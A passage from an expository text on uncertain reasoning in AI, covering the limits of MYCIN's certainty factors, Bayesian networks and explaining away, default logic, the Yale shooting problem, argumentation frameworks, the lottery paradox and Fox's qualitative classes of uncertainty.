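MYCIN's formula amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios, so it is valid only when the findings are conditionally independent. It would again count the patient's complaint and her sister's report as separate evidence. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, gives another example. After the Chernobyl accident, someone hears from radio, television and newspapers that thousands have died, and grows more confident with each report, then learns that all three came from one unconfirmed telephone interview. MYCIN's formula combines three reports with a factor of 0.5 each into 0.875, whether they come from three witnesses or from one.

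MYCIN's formula requires stronger independence assumptions than the simple Bayesian model that its designers had rejected. The Bayesian model requires findings to be independent given each disease. MYCIN's formula also requires them to be independent given that the disease is absent, and this condition almost always fails when there are more than two possibilities. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of identifying an unknown aircraft. Speed and size might be independent among aircraft of any one type. But among all aircraft that are not fighters, a fast one is more likely to be an airliner than a light plane, and is therefore likely to be large. MYCIN had many organisms to choose between, so it routinely broke this condition.

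Some defenders of certainty factors and fuzzy logic replied that their methods made no assumptions about independence. Henrion compared this to a settler in Alaska who hopes to cope with winter by adopting a tropical language that has no word for snow. Schocken (2013), in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems*, supported this point by proving that MYCIN's formulas agree with the designers' own probabilistic definition only when the evidence is conditionally independent. But Schocken thought that experienced builders knew this in practice and added intermediate steps to their rules until the remaining findings were roughly independent.

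The formula for chains has a separate gap, because the single number on a MYCIN rule doesn't cover what follows when the premise is false. Suppose we know only that a person likes solo trips. The factor for "extrovert" is −0.5, so MYCIN's formula gives 0 for social work. But if introverts are less likely to do social work, the solo trips are evidence against it. Heckerman gives the link from introvert to social work a factor of −0.4 and gets −0.2 on his symmetrical scale.

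### Comparing the formulas with probability

*A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise and Henrion, 2013), another paper from the mid-1980s, compared MYCIN's formulas and those of fuzzy logic with probability calculations that make their assumptions explicit. If two statements, A and B, each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true depends on how much they overlap.

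| Assumption | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Independence | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| As little overlap as possible | 0.2 | 1 |

MYCIN and fuzzy logic both take the smaller number for "and" and the larger for "or", which gives the first row. The formulas therefore behave like probability calculations that assume maximum correlation. If A and B were diagnoses that exclude each other, "A and B" would be impossible, but the formula would still give it as much support as the weaker of the two.

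Wise and Henrion also found that strengthening a MYCIN rule could make its conclusion less likely when the evidence had pushed a premise below its prior probability. The likely cause is that values are multiplied along a chain, so a premise at −0.5 gives −0.2 through a rule of 0.4, but −0.4 through a stronger rule of 0.8. In the version of MYCIN that Heckerman describes, negative premises count as 0, which would prevent this reversal but cause the gap described above.

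Wise and Henrion's trial on a small set of rules for diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents was less clear-cut. They measured each method against a probability distribution that added as little information as possible to the stated rules. In one of four similar tests, the average error on the intermediate statements was 0.36 for fuzzy logic, 0.24 for MYCIN and 0.08 for a method that assumed independence. On the accident types themselves, though, MYCIN came closer than the independence method. They presented the trial as an illustration, and one rule set is not enough to rank the methods.

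The flaws mattered little for MYCIN's own job. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the certainty factors to coarser scales. With factors rounded to the nearest 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. Even with only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain that MYCIN's chains of rules were short, that a single rule often settled a conclusion, and that one drug covers many organisms. These results are good evidence only about infections. Henrion cites an early comparison by MYCIN's designers in which the combined factor moved in the wrong direction in 25% of cases. He complains that other builders adopted certainty factors without checking whether their own problems tolerated errors as well as MYCIN's did.

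### An alarm with two causes

The deepest fault was treating uncertain rules as if they were logical ones, and better numbers could not have fixed it. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, however we learned that they are parallel and whatever else we know. A logical rule is therefore self-contained, so a programmer can add or remove it without rereading the others. MYCIN's designers wanted the same convenience, but *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013) reports that they conceded many of their rules were not self-contained.

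A burglar alarm shows why. Suppose that on any night a burglary has a probability of 0.01 and so does an earthquake, that neither affects the other, and that the alarm sounds whenever at least one of them happens and never otherwise. In 10,000 nights we should expect:

| | Nights | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 1 | sounds |
| Burglary only | 99 | sounds |
| Earthquake only | 99 | sounds |
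| Neither | 9,801 | silent |

The alarm sounds on 199 nights, and a burglary happens on 100 of them, so hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to about 0.50. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only 100 of those nights remain possible, with a burglary on one of them, and the probability falls back to 0.01. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer a reason to suspect a burglar. Researchers call this explaining away.

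A rule-based program would naturally have the rules "if alarm, then burglary" and "if earthquake, then alarm". News of an earthquake then strengthens "alarm", which strengthens "burglary", although the news should weaken "burglary". With the factors in Heckerman's version of the story, a radio report of an earthquake gives a burglary a factor of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, even if nobody has heard the alarm.

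A rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a factor of −0.7, would be right only when the alarm has sounded. It would also lower the probability of a burglary on nights when the alarm is silent or nobody has checked it. Nothing in the table justifies this, since the rate of burglary among the 100 earthquake nights is still 1 in 100. Because the effect of an earthquake depends on other facts, a safe set of rules would need a separate rule for every combination of observations.

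MYCIN contained a partial fix of this kind. Henrion cites its rule that if a patient has a petechial rash (pinpoint bleeding under the skin) and does not have leukaemia, then the bacterium *Neisseria* may be present. The rule excludes leukaemia because leukaemia could explain the rash. A system that also diagnosed leukaemia would need the reverse rule, that a rash without *Neisseria* may mean leukaemia, and each rule would then depend on the other's conclusion. It would be simpler to record once that either disease can cause the rash, and to use general principles of inference to reach a diagnosis.

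### Rules and whole models

Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) calls the two approaches extensional and intensional. In an extensional system such as MYCIN, a number belongs to a rule and works as an instruction. For example, a rule might raise the belief in a burglary by a set amount when the alarm sounds, whatever else is known. In an intensional system, a number describes a set of possible worlds, like the nights in the table. "Given the alarm, burglary has probability 0.50" then means that half of the worlds with an alarm contain a burglary. If we learn something more, the set of worlds changes, and the probability may no longer be 0.50. The extensional approach is quick because each step uses only the numbers attached to the rules and facts involved. The intensional approach gives the right answer to every question the model covers, but seems to require the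 whole table.

Part of the trouble is that some rules run from cause to effect and others from effect to cause. "Fire causes smoke" lets us expect smoke when there is a fire, and "smoke suggests fire" lets us explain smoke by a fire. Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, argues that almost every rule of thumb is one of these two kinds. If someone saw smoke, that is evidence of fire, but expecting smoke only because someone has switched on a smoke machine is not. A program that stores only one number for "smoke" cannot distinguish these cases.

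### What a Bayesian network adds

A Bayesian network defines the probability of every possible world without listing them all in one table. The builder draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, here from burglary to alarm and from earthquake to alarm. Each variable needs only a small table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The program multiplies entries from these tables to get the probability of any possible world. For a night with a burglary, no earthquake and an alarm, that is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.0099, or 99 nights in 10,000. Adding up the probabilities of the worlds that fit the evidence produces explaining away without a special rule.

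Heckerman's fuller version has six variables. Mr Holmes hears from two neighbours, the joker Dr Watson and the more reliable Mrs Gibbons, that his alarm is ringing, and a newscast may report an earthquake. Each call depends only on the alarm, and the newscast only on the earthquake, so the probability of any complete combination is

P(b) × P(e) × P(a | b, e) × P(n | e) × P(w | a) × P(g | a)

where the letters stand for burglary, earthquake, alarm, newscast, Watson's call and Gibbons's call. The tables contain 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 numbers, and a full table for six yes-or-no variables would need 63. With Heckerman's figures, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary from 0.0001 to about 0.0016, and the newscast cuts it to about 0.0006.

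Those results also show that MYCIN's formulas were partly right. The two calls multiply the odds of a burglary by about 16, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.94, and the chain of MYCIN rules from the calls to the burglary also gives 0.94. The two approaches agree as long as all the reasoning runs from effects to causes. When the newscast is added, the rules raise the certainty factor to 0.99, but the network lowers the probability of a burglary.

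This largely answers the objection that a program needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. If each of thirty yes-or-no variables has at most three direct causes, the network needs at most 240 numbers, compared with more than a billion for the full table. The saving depends on the world being sparse, meaning that each variable has few direct causes. A variable with ten needs 1,024 numbers unless the builder finds a simpler pattern in them. Henrion, following Pearl, argued that people's own knowledge must be sparse too, because nobody remembers a billion probabilities. People also find it easier to say whether one thing directly affects another than to put a number on the effect.

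MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, but numbers are easier to get in the other direction, because doctors prefer to judge how often a disease produces a symptom. That figure is also more stable, because the probability of a disease given a symptom changes whenever the disease, or any other cause of the symptom, becomes more common.

Calculation remained difficult. When two variables connect by more than one path, quick local methods can count the same evidence twice, and Henrion acknowledged in 1986 that no convenient general solution yet existed. He suggested, among other things, generating many random possible worlds from the network and counting those that fit the evidence, which gives an approximate answer. Even so, Shortliffe himself came round to belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that they overcome many of the limitations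 of certainty factors.

A network is also less convenient to extend than a rule system, where rules can be added one at a time. If the network's builder had overlooked earthquakes, adding them later would require rewriting the alarm's table.

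## How can logic deal with exceptions and contradictions?

MYCIN went wrong partly because its rules applied just as strongly whatever else the program learned. Doyle's "unless" rules make exceptions explicit, but their designer still has to decide when a program may assume that no exception applies, which conclusions it should withdraw when one turns up, and what it should do when two rules conflict. Logicians worked on these questions through the 1980s and 1990s, while probabilists replied that conditional probabilities already handled most of them.

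### Birds, penguins and default rules

A default rule normally holds but can have exceptions. The standard example is "birds fly". If we learn only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we take the conclusion back. In classical logic, "all birds fly" is false, and we can't correct it by listing the exceptions because nobody could list them all.

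Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated the conclusions of such rules as beliefs that later observations may overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the form of a default in his logic as

(γ : θ) / τ

which means: if γ is known, and nothing shows that θ is false, conclude τ. For Tweety the rule is (bird : flies) / flies. Reiter applied such rules to the known facts until no more of them could add anything, on condition that nothing in the final set of conclusions contradicted any θ along the way. He called the result an extension.

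If Tweety is a penguin, two rules apply, (bird : flies) / flies and (penguin : does not fly) / does not fly. Whichever rule the program uses first blocks the other, so there are two extensions, or possible sets of conclusions, and Tweety flies in one of them. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposed preferring the more specific rule. All penguins are birds but not all birds are penguins, so the penguin rule takes priority.

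That principle does not settle every conflict. In another example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Neither group contains the other. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one extension, which is useful for surveying the options but risky as a basis for belief.

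Default logic also has two technical weaknesses. First, some sets of rules have no extension. An example is a rule that concludes "not θ" whenever nothing shows that θ is false, because using the rule removes the condition for using it. Second, to check that nothing shows θ to be false, a program has to establish that no proof of "not θ" exists. No program can do that in every case once the language includes "all" and "some".

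### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers hoped above all that defaults would solve what McCarthy and Hayes had called the frame problem. Suppose that John wakes up and then eats breakfast. To prove in classical logic that he is still awake, we need an axiom that breakfast does not send people to sleep, and a similar axiom for every other pair of a fact and an event that leaves it unchanged. It would be far easier to use a single default, that a fact stays true through an event unless something is abnormal about that event. McCarthy's method, circumscription, then assumes no more abnormalities than the known facts require.

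In 1986 Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very small story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The program knows four things:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading a gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which makes the shot abnormal with respect to staying alive.
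4. Facts persist through events unless there is an abnormality.

Nobody doubts that the person ends up dead. But two versions of the story satisfy all four statements.

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | The shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded | The wait unloads the gun |

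The unintended version comes from working backwards. If the shot was normal, the person survived it, so the gun cannot have been loaded and something abnormal must have happened during the wait. Each version needs exactly one abnormality. A program that accepts only what is true in both versions cannot determine whether the person is alive or dead.

Hanks and McDermott showed that Reiter's logic and the logic McDermott had developed with Doyle gave the same two outcomes, so the result did not depend on circumscription. McDermott was therefore criticizing an approach he had helped develop, on the problem it was supposed to solve, and the paper won a best-paper award. By 1989 there had been so many replies that Baker and Ginsberg (1989), presenting their own in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wondered what another could add.

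Several of the replies worked. Yoav Shoham preferred the version of events in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and in that version the victim dies. But Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this preference would be wrong if years passed before the shot, since by then someone would probably have unloaded the gun. They also objected that such repairs worked backwards, because researchers already knew the right answer, looked for a preference that produced it, and then expressed the preference in logic. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", they wrote. The problem still damaged the hope that one simple addition to classical logic would handle defaults in every field without anyone having to check the results.

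A probabilist would object that the logics counted a death from a loaded gun and a gun that unloads itself as equally odd, although we expect the first. If the gun stays loaded through the wait with probability 0.99, and a shot from a loaded gun kills with probability 0.95, then the person dies with probability 0.94, while the probability that the gun unloads itself is only 0.01. A Bayesian network with arrows from each moment to the next gives these figures without any special preference about time, although somebody has to supply the numbers and the direction of the arrows.

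### Arguments that attack one another

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to handle conflict that ignores the content of the rules and considers only which arguments attack which. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks itself or another member, and if the set attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred set is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set.

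Hunter (2018), in *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation*, gives a medical example with three arguments about a patient with high blood pressure:

- D: the patient should have a diuretic.
- B: the patient should have a betablocker.
- E: the patient has emphysema, so a betablocker is unsafe.

The patient should have only one of the two drugs, so D and B attack each other. E attacks B, and nothing attacks E.

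| Set | Do members attack each other? | Does the set answer every attack? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | No | Yes, D attacks B | Yes |
| B | No | No, nothing attacks E | No |
| E | No | Yes, there is no attack to answer | Yes |
| D and E | No | Yes | Yes, and preferred |
| Any set with B and another argument | Yes | | No |

The patient gets the diuretic. Without E, there would be two preferred sets, D alone and B alone, and no reason to choose between them. If a nurse then discovers that the emphysema diagnosis belongs to another patient's file, her argument attacks E and reopens the choice. New arguments can therefore overturn or restore conclusions, although each argument may use only classical logic internally.

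Arguments in Dung's theory are not assigned strengths, unlike those in Fox's own logic of argumentation or in later systems that attach probabilities to arguments. This is convenient when nobody can measure strength, but it makes the results depend on what people choose to count as an attack. If someone recorded "betablockers are slightly more expensive" as an attack on B, it would rule out the drug as firmly as the emphysema does.

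Attacks on an argument differ in kind, as they did for Harry, the man born in Bermuda. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting attacks, which target the conclusion, from undercutting attacks, which target the step from the premises to the conclusion. For example, we might conclude that a vase is red because it looks red. The potter's word that it is white would rebut this argument, and learning that a red lamp is shining on the vase would undercut it. Hunter instead uses "undercut" for an attack on a premise. In his example, we plan to take the metro because it is efficient, then hear of a strike, which attacks the premise that the metro is efficient.

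Pollock's distinction has an exact counterpart in probability. Suppose that in white light 95% of red vases look red, and 1% of other vases do. A red appearance then has a likelihood ratio of 95. Under a red lamp every vase looks red, so the ratio falls to 1 and the probability that the vase is red returns to its prior. The lamp explains away the vase's appearance, just as the earthquake explained away the alarm. The potter's testimony has its own likelihood ratio, well below 1, so it can push the probability below the prior.

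### Conditioning already withdraws conclusions

Probabilists generally reply that exceptions need no new logic, because a conditional probability can rise or fall when the condition changes. Let P(flies | bird) be 0.95 and P(flies | penguin) be 0.01. Here is one population of 10,000 birds that fits both.

| | Flies | Does not fly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Other birds | 9,499 | 401 | 9,900 |
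| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

When we learn that Tweety is a bird, we believe to degree 0.95 that Tweety flies. When we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we look only at the first row, and our degree of belief falls to 0.01. We don't have to state that the penguin rule takes priority, because conditioning always uses all the evidence, and Tweety being a penguin already implies that Tweety is a bird.

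Together, the two figures imply that at most about 5% of birds are penguins. If P(flies | bird) is 0.95, then 500 in every 10,000 birds are flightless. Since 99% of penguins are flightless, at most 505 of the 10,000 can be penguins.

*Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) uses the same kind of bound to show a problem with reading "birds fly" as a belief about a single bird. Suppose a zookeeper already believes to degree 0.9 that a particular bird is a penguin. For this bird, P(flies | bird) can be at most 0.1/0.9 + 0.01, or about 0.12, so "birds fly" is false as a statement of his belief about it, even though he has not changed his mind about birds. The default therefore has to be a claim about birds in general. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* reads it as a statistic, and a further step is needed to get from that statistic to a degree of belief about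 one bird.

Conditioning alone also doesn't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist. Suppose that 90% of Quakers and 10% of Republicans are pacifists. The proportion of pacifists among Republican Quakers could still be anything from 0% to 100%, since Republican Quakers may be a tiny part of both groups. Without figures for Republican Quakers or an assumption about independence, a probabilist is no better placed than the sceptical reasoner with two extensions.

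### Defaults as probabilities close to 1

The philosopher Ernest Adams in 1975, and later Pearl, connected the two approaches more closely by reading the default "if A, normally B" as P(B | A) > 1 − ε, where ε is a very small positive number. A conclusion follows from a set of defaults if we can bring its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of all the defaults close enough to 1.

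In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor interpreted defaults without probabilities. They assumed that a reasoner ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. "If A, normally B" then means that B is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true. Tweety flies in the most normal worlds where Tweety is a bird, but not in the most normal worlds where Tweety is a penguin.

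They found a short list of inference rules that exactly describes such reasoners, and recognised that Adams had already studied the same system. *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* reports Hector Geffner's proof that the probabilistic reading and the ranking of worlds give the same conclusions from any set of defaults, so the logical and probabilistic approaches are equivalent at least here.

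The table gives four of the rules, with examples based on Kraus and colleagues' racehorse, Fireball. The last column gives the lowest probability the conclusion can have if each premise has probability 0.95.

| Rule | Example | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | We expect rain. If it rains, Fireball normally wins. So Fireball normally wins. | 0.90 |
| Cautious monotony | We expect rain. Fireball normally wins. So even if it rains, Fireball normally wins. | 0.95 |
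| And | We expect rain. Fireball normally wins. So we expect rain and a win. | 0.90 |
| Or | Fireball normally wins in rain, and normally wins in snow. So Fireball normally wins if there is rain or snow. | 0.90 |

For the first row, the guaranteed probability is 0.95 × 0.95. It falls with each further link and is below one half after 14 links. The losses vanish as ε shrinks towards zero, which is why Adams's reading supports rules that a fixed threshold does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the failure with a threshold of one half. If 3/4 of vegans are environmentalists, and 2/3 of environmentalist vegans avoid palm oil, it may be that only 1/2 of vegans avoid it. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* works out how much each rule loses at any level of probability, so a designer can keep the rules and track the losses.

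*Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) objects that the equivalence requires conditional probabilities infinitely close to 1, which nobody finds in a real field. It also points out that subclasses vanish under this requirement. With ordinary probabilities, penguins could be up to 5% of birds, but that limit shrinks to zero as the two defaults approach certainty.

The shared rules are also very cautious. They don't let us infer "green birds normally fly" from "birds normally fly", because green birds could be another exception. Pearl's System Z ranks the defaults and allows this inference, but it treats penguins as abnormal birds in every respect, so the default that birds normally have wings no longer applies to them.

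### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

So far, the reasoner has simply believed the conclusion that a default led to. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 that it is dangerous to believe a statement just because it is very probable. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, and we believe any statement with a probability of at least 0.999.

1. Ticket 1 loses with probability 0.999, so we believe that it will lose.
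2. The same is true of ticket 2, and of every other ticket up to 1,000.
3. If we may join beliefs with "and", we believe that every ticket will lose.
4. We also believe that one ticket will win.

Raising the threshold does not help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery. The problem is not limited to logicians. Cheeseman had suggested treating statements with probabilities close to 0 or 1 as settled. Kyburg (2013), in *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, replied that joining enough such statements with "and" produces one that Cheeseman would have to call impossible.

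The lottery paradox also arises in default logic. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and a program has the rule "a ticket normally loses". It can apply the rule to any 999 tickets and must then conclude that the remaining one wins. This gives 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner. A credulous program accepts one extension and so picks a winner arbitrarily. A sceptical program accepts only what holds in every extension, so it can conclude nothing about any particular ticket.

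One response is to give up outright belief and keep only the probabilities. Each ticket loses with probability 0.999, the first 500 tickets all lose with probability 0.5, and there is no paradox. This is the natural response for a strict Bayesian. The drawback is that the reasoner must carry every uncertainty through every calculation and still take some statements as given in order to condition on them.

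Kyburg preferred to drop the rule that accepting two statements means accepting their conjunction. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg, 2013), a paper from the 1990s, shows that this gives up less than it appears to. If k statements each have a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε, whether or not they are independent. With ε = 0.001, ten accepted statements have a joint probability of at least 0.99, and it takes at least 1,000 to produce a contradiction. So a program may reason freely from any single accepted statement, and from several if it keeps track of how many it uses.

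Kyburg also tied the threshold for accepting a statement to the stakes. If nobody in a given situation will ever face odds longer than 99 to 1, a probability above 0.99 can be treated as certainty. His best argument for tolerating inconsistency comes from scientific measurement. We can be confident that each of 1,000 measurements lies within three standard deviations of the truth, and also confident that at least one does not, yet we have no reason to discard any particular one.

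Other approaches let a reasoner combine its beliefs but restrict what it may believe in the first place. Accepting each probable statement that is consistent with those already accepted isn't enough, because the result depends on the order in which the statements are considered. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a reasoner that considers ticket 1,000 last will already believe that every other ticket loses, so it will conclude that ticket 1,000 wins.

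*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) develops Hannes Leitgeb's rule that a reasoner's strongest belief must be stable. With a threshold of one half, this means that its probability must stay above one half whenever the reasoner learns something compatible with it. The belief that ticket 1 will lose a fair lottery fails this test. If we learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, the probability that ticket 1 will lose would fall to exactly one half. So the rule allows no belief about individual tickets, and no contradiction follows.

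Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly instead proposed rejecting a possible answer only when it is much less probable than the most probable one. All 1,000 tickets are equally likely to win, so again we reject none.

Both rules depend on how finely the reasoner divides the possibilities. Suppose that the doctor of the weight-loss patient gives dieting a probability of 0.9 and an ulcer 0.1. Dieting is stable, and she may believe in it. Now, without learning anything new about the patient, she also asks on which of 200 equally likely days the dieting began, so each day has a probability of 0.0045. If she learned that the cause was either an ulcer or dieting that began on 3 March, an ulcer would be far more probable, so dieting is no longer stable and she must stop believing in it. Lin and Kelly's rule does worse. If it rejects every answer less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one, it rejects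 all 200 days, and she must believe in the ulcer, which has a probability of only 0.1.

The restrictions therefore suit reasoners who face a fixed question with a short list of answers. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the stability requirement, partly because the requirement places implausible limits on what people can believe. For a program that draws many conclusions from a large store of facts, Kyburg's approach seems safer, because counting a result's premises shows how far to trust it.

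*Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) grades beliefs from "acceptable" to "certain", so the belief that some ticket wins can be stronger than the belief that none does. But it makes a conclusion as strong as its weakest premise, so a conclusion that relies on 1,000 equally strong premises is as strong as one that relies on a single premise. MYCIN treated "and" in the same way. The lottery shows why this is a mistake, since each ticket will probably lose but they probably won't all lose.

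### When sources contradict each other

In the lottery, each belief was reasonable and the contradiction appeared only when we joined them, but sometimes the information itself is contradictory. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice sees a blue cube on a table, and Bob, standing beside her, insists that it is an orange sphere.

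In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program that stored both statements could prove that the moon is made of cheese. One remedy is to reason from the largest consistent parts of the information. Suppose that the program holds three items:

- Alice: the object is a blue cube, and it is on the table.
- Bob: the object is not a blue cube, and it is on the table.
- A sensor: the lamp is on.

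The two largest consistent parts are Alice's report with the sensor's and Bob's report with the sensor's. In both, the lamp is on and the object is on the table, so the program can accept these claims and suspend judgment on the shape. Systems of arguments reach a similar result if, as in Hunter's version, the premises of each argument must be consistent. Alice's and Bob's reports then support separate arguments that attack each other, and no conclusion about the moon follows.

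Probability has no direct way to take in such a contradiction. Two statements that cannot both be true have a joint probability of zero, so conditioning on them with Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. The probabilist must first redescribe the evidence as "Alice reports a cube and Bob reports a sphere", which is possible. Suppose the two shapes are equally probable beforehand, Alice is right 90% of the time and Bob 80%, and their errors are independent. The odds in favour of the cube are then 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4, a probability of about 0.69. Unlike the consistent parts, this result shows which witness to believe and how far. But it requires knowing how reliable each witness is and assuming that their errors are independent, which a program that merges databases from strangers may be unable to do.

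Classical logic misses conflicts between sources that are logically consistent. *Resolving Conflicting Arguments under Uncertainties* (Ng, Wong and Low, 2013) describes two legal databases. In one, a fingerprint on an object means that the person who left it is the murderer. In the other, that person is either the murderer or the object's lawful owner. A program that merges the databases will conclude that the person is the murderer, because the first rule is consistent with the second and implies it. Ng and colleagues let the second rule attack the first, so the accusation stands only if a further argument rules out ownership. A probabilist would be equally cautious after asking how often innocent owners leave fingerprints, provided that someone had noticed the second explanation.

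Defaults have a clearer advantage over probabilities when the absence of a record is itself informative. A travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in a database tells the client that there is none. The agent relies on a convention that the database lists every flight, and doesn't need to estimate the probability that one is missing. If the database is known to be incomplete, the convention fails, and the agent needs to know how often flights are missing.

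## Is one number enough to describe uncertainty?

A reasoner can be uncertain because a lottery is fair, because two witnesses contradict each other, or because a database has gaps. Fox's first argument for extending probability starts from these differences, and in 1985 he wrote short logic programs that define three kinds of uncertainty. Cox's derivation, by contrast, begins by assuming that one number covers every kind.

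### Possible, plausible and probable

Fox calls a claim possible if none of its necessary conditions is violated. Ordinary evidence against a claim doesn't make it impossible, and neither does ignorance about whether its necessary conditions hold. A claim is plausible if it is possible and there is an argument for it, such as an analogy or a derivation from a causal model. It is probable if it is possible and at least one item of evidence favours it, such as an observation or a report. A claim can't be called plausible or probable if a rival that excludes it has better support.

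The patient who has lost weight shows how the labels work. The hypothesis is that she has a stomach ulcer.

| Label | Why the ulcer earns it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | She has a stomach, and nobody has established a cause that rules an ulcer out | Surgeons removed her stomach years ago |
| Plausible | Ulcers can discourage eating, which would explain the weight loss | A rival that excludes an ulcer has a stronger argument |
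| Probable | She has pain after meals | A rival that excludes an ulcer has stronger evidence |

"Probable" has an unusual meaning here. With the earlier figures, pain raises the probability of an ulcer in a 20-year-old from 1% to only about 4%, but Fox's program would still call the ulcer probable. Evidence of dieting would not change that, because a person can diet and have an ulcer too. Fox writes that a diagnosis must be possible to receive either of the other two labels, but his printed rules for those labels omit this test, so if run literally they would still call an ulcer probable in a patient with no stomach.

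Fox also gave rules for revising the labels. Suppose evidence favours a peptic ulcer and counts against stomach cancer, and an endoscopy then shows a clear ulcer. The program accepts this conclusive finding without weighing it against the other evidence. If there is a conclusive argument for a claim but also compelling evidence against it, the program reports the inconsistency or examines the sources.

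Fox's example of aggregation is less convincing. A rule recommends surveillance of any country whose imminent invasion is "ambiguous", and he suggests that an invasion of Monrovia might count as ambiguous however much evidence there is against it, because some other country would gain by invading. This looks like an error that Cheeseman lists as common in AI, confusing the importance of a hypothesis with its probability. An unlikely invasion can justify surveillance because a surprise would do so much harm.

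### The argument from history

In 2003 Fox supported his distinctions with history. The philosopher Ian Hacking had suggested that theories of probability have moved within a fairly constant space of ideas since about 1660. Fox gave this space two main dimensions. One separates events that depend on chance, such as the fall of a die, from events that a theory explains, such as the position of a planet. The other separates objective probability from subjective probability. In his account, Bayesians collapsed the space in three moves:

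1. They represent all uncertainty about a statement by one number.
2. They treat chances as probabilities, and treat logic as the special case in which every degree of belief is 0 or 1.
3. They apply the same theorems to subjective probabilities as to objective ones.

Fox admired the elegance of the result but complained that it ignores the older concepts without unifying them. He also pointed to the everyday English words "possibly", "plausibly", "probably", "potentially", "provisionally", "presumably" and "perhaps". He suspected that such words summarise a speaker's reasons. "Presumably" suggests that nobody has found grounds to exclude the claim, and "potentially" suggests that it may become true unless we act.

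The history gives Fox only weak evidence that we need another kind of number. Most of the disputes he describes are about what a probability is, and people who disagree about that still use the same arithmetic. Cheeseman claimed that his own definition covered the frequency, propensity, logical and subjective concepts. The vocabulary is better evidence, because it shows that people find it useful to tell others the reasons for a belief as well as its strength.

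### Six classes, from open to certain

Logic alone can give such words exact meanings. *Dialectic reasoning with inconsistent information*, a 1993 paper by Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox (2013), sorts claims by the arguments a program can build for and against them from a database. It defines five classes, from "supported" to "certain". Fox's 2003 list has a sixth, "open", at the bottom.

One of their examples is a doctor's record of a man with stomach pain. He reports immediate pain after some meals and delayed pain after others. The doctor believes that immediate pain indicates a gastric ulcer, that delayed pain indicates a duodenal ulcer (one just beyond the stomach), and that the two ulcers don't occur together. These five items cannot all be true. If we add the unrelated fact that he is 50, the record has an example of every class.

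| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The program's language can express the claim | He has a broken leg (before the doctor enters the delayed pain) |
| Supported | There is an argument for it, perhaps from contradictory data | He has a broken leg (after the doctor enters the delayed pain) |
| Plausible | There is an argument for it from consistent data, and perhaps one against it | He has a gastric ulcer |
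| Probable | There is a consistent argument for it and none against it | He has an ulcer of one kind or the other |
| Confirmed | In addition, there is no consistent argument against any premise of its argument | He is 50 |
| Certain | It is true by logic alone | He has a gastric ulcer or he does not |

In the fourth row, "he has an ulcer" is probable because no consistent part of the database implies that he has neither kind of ulcer. It is not confirmed, because the program can attack the premises. For example, the delayed pain implies a duodenal ulcer, which rules out a gastric one, and without a gastric ulcer he would have had no immediate pain.

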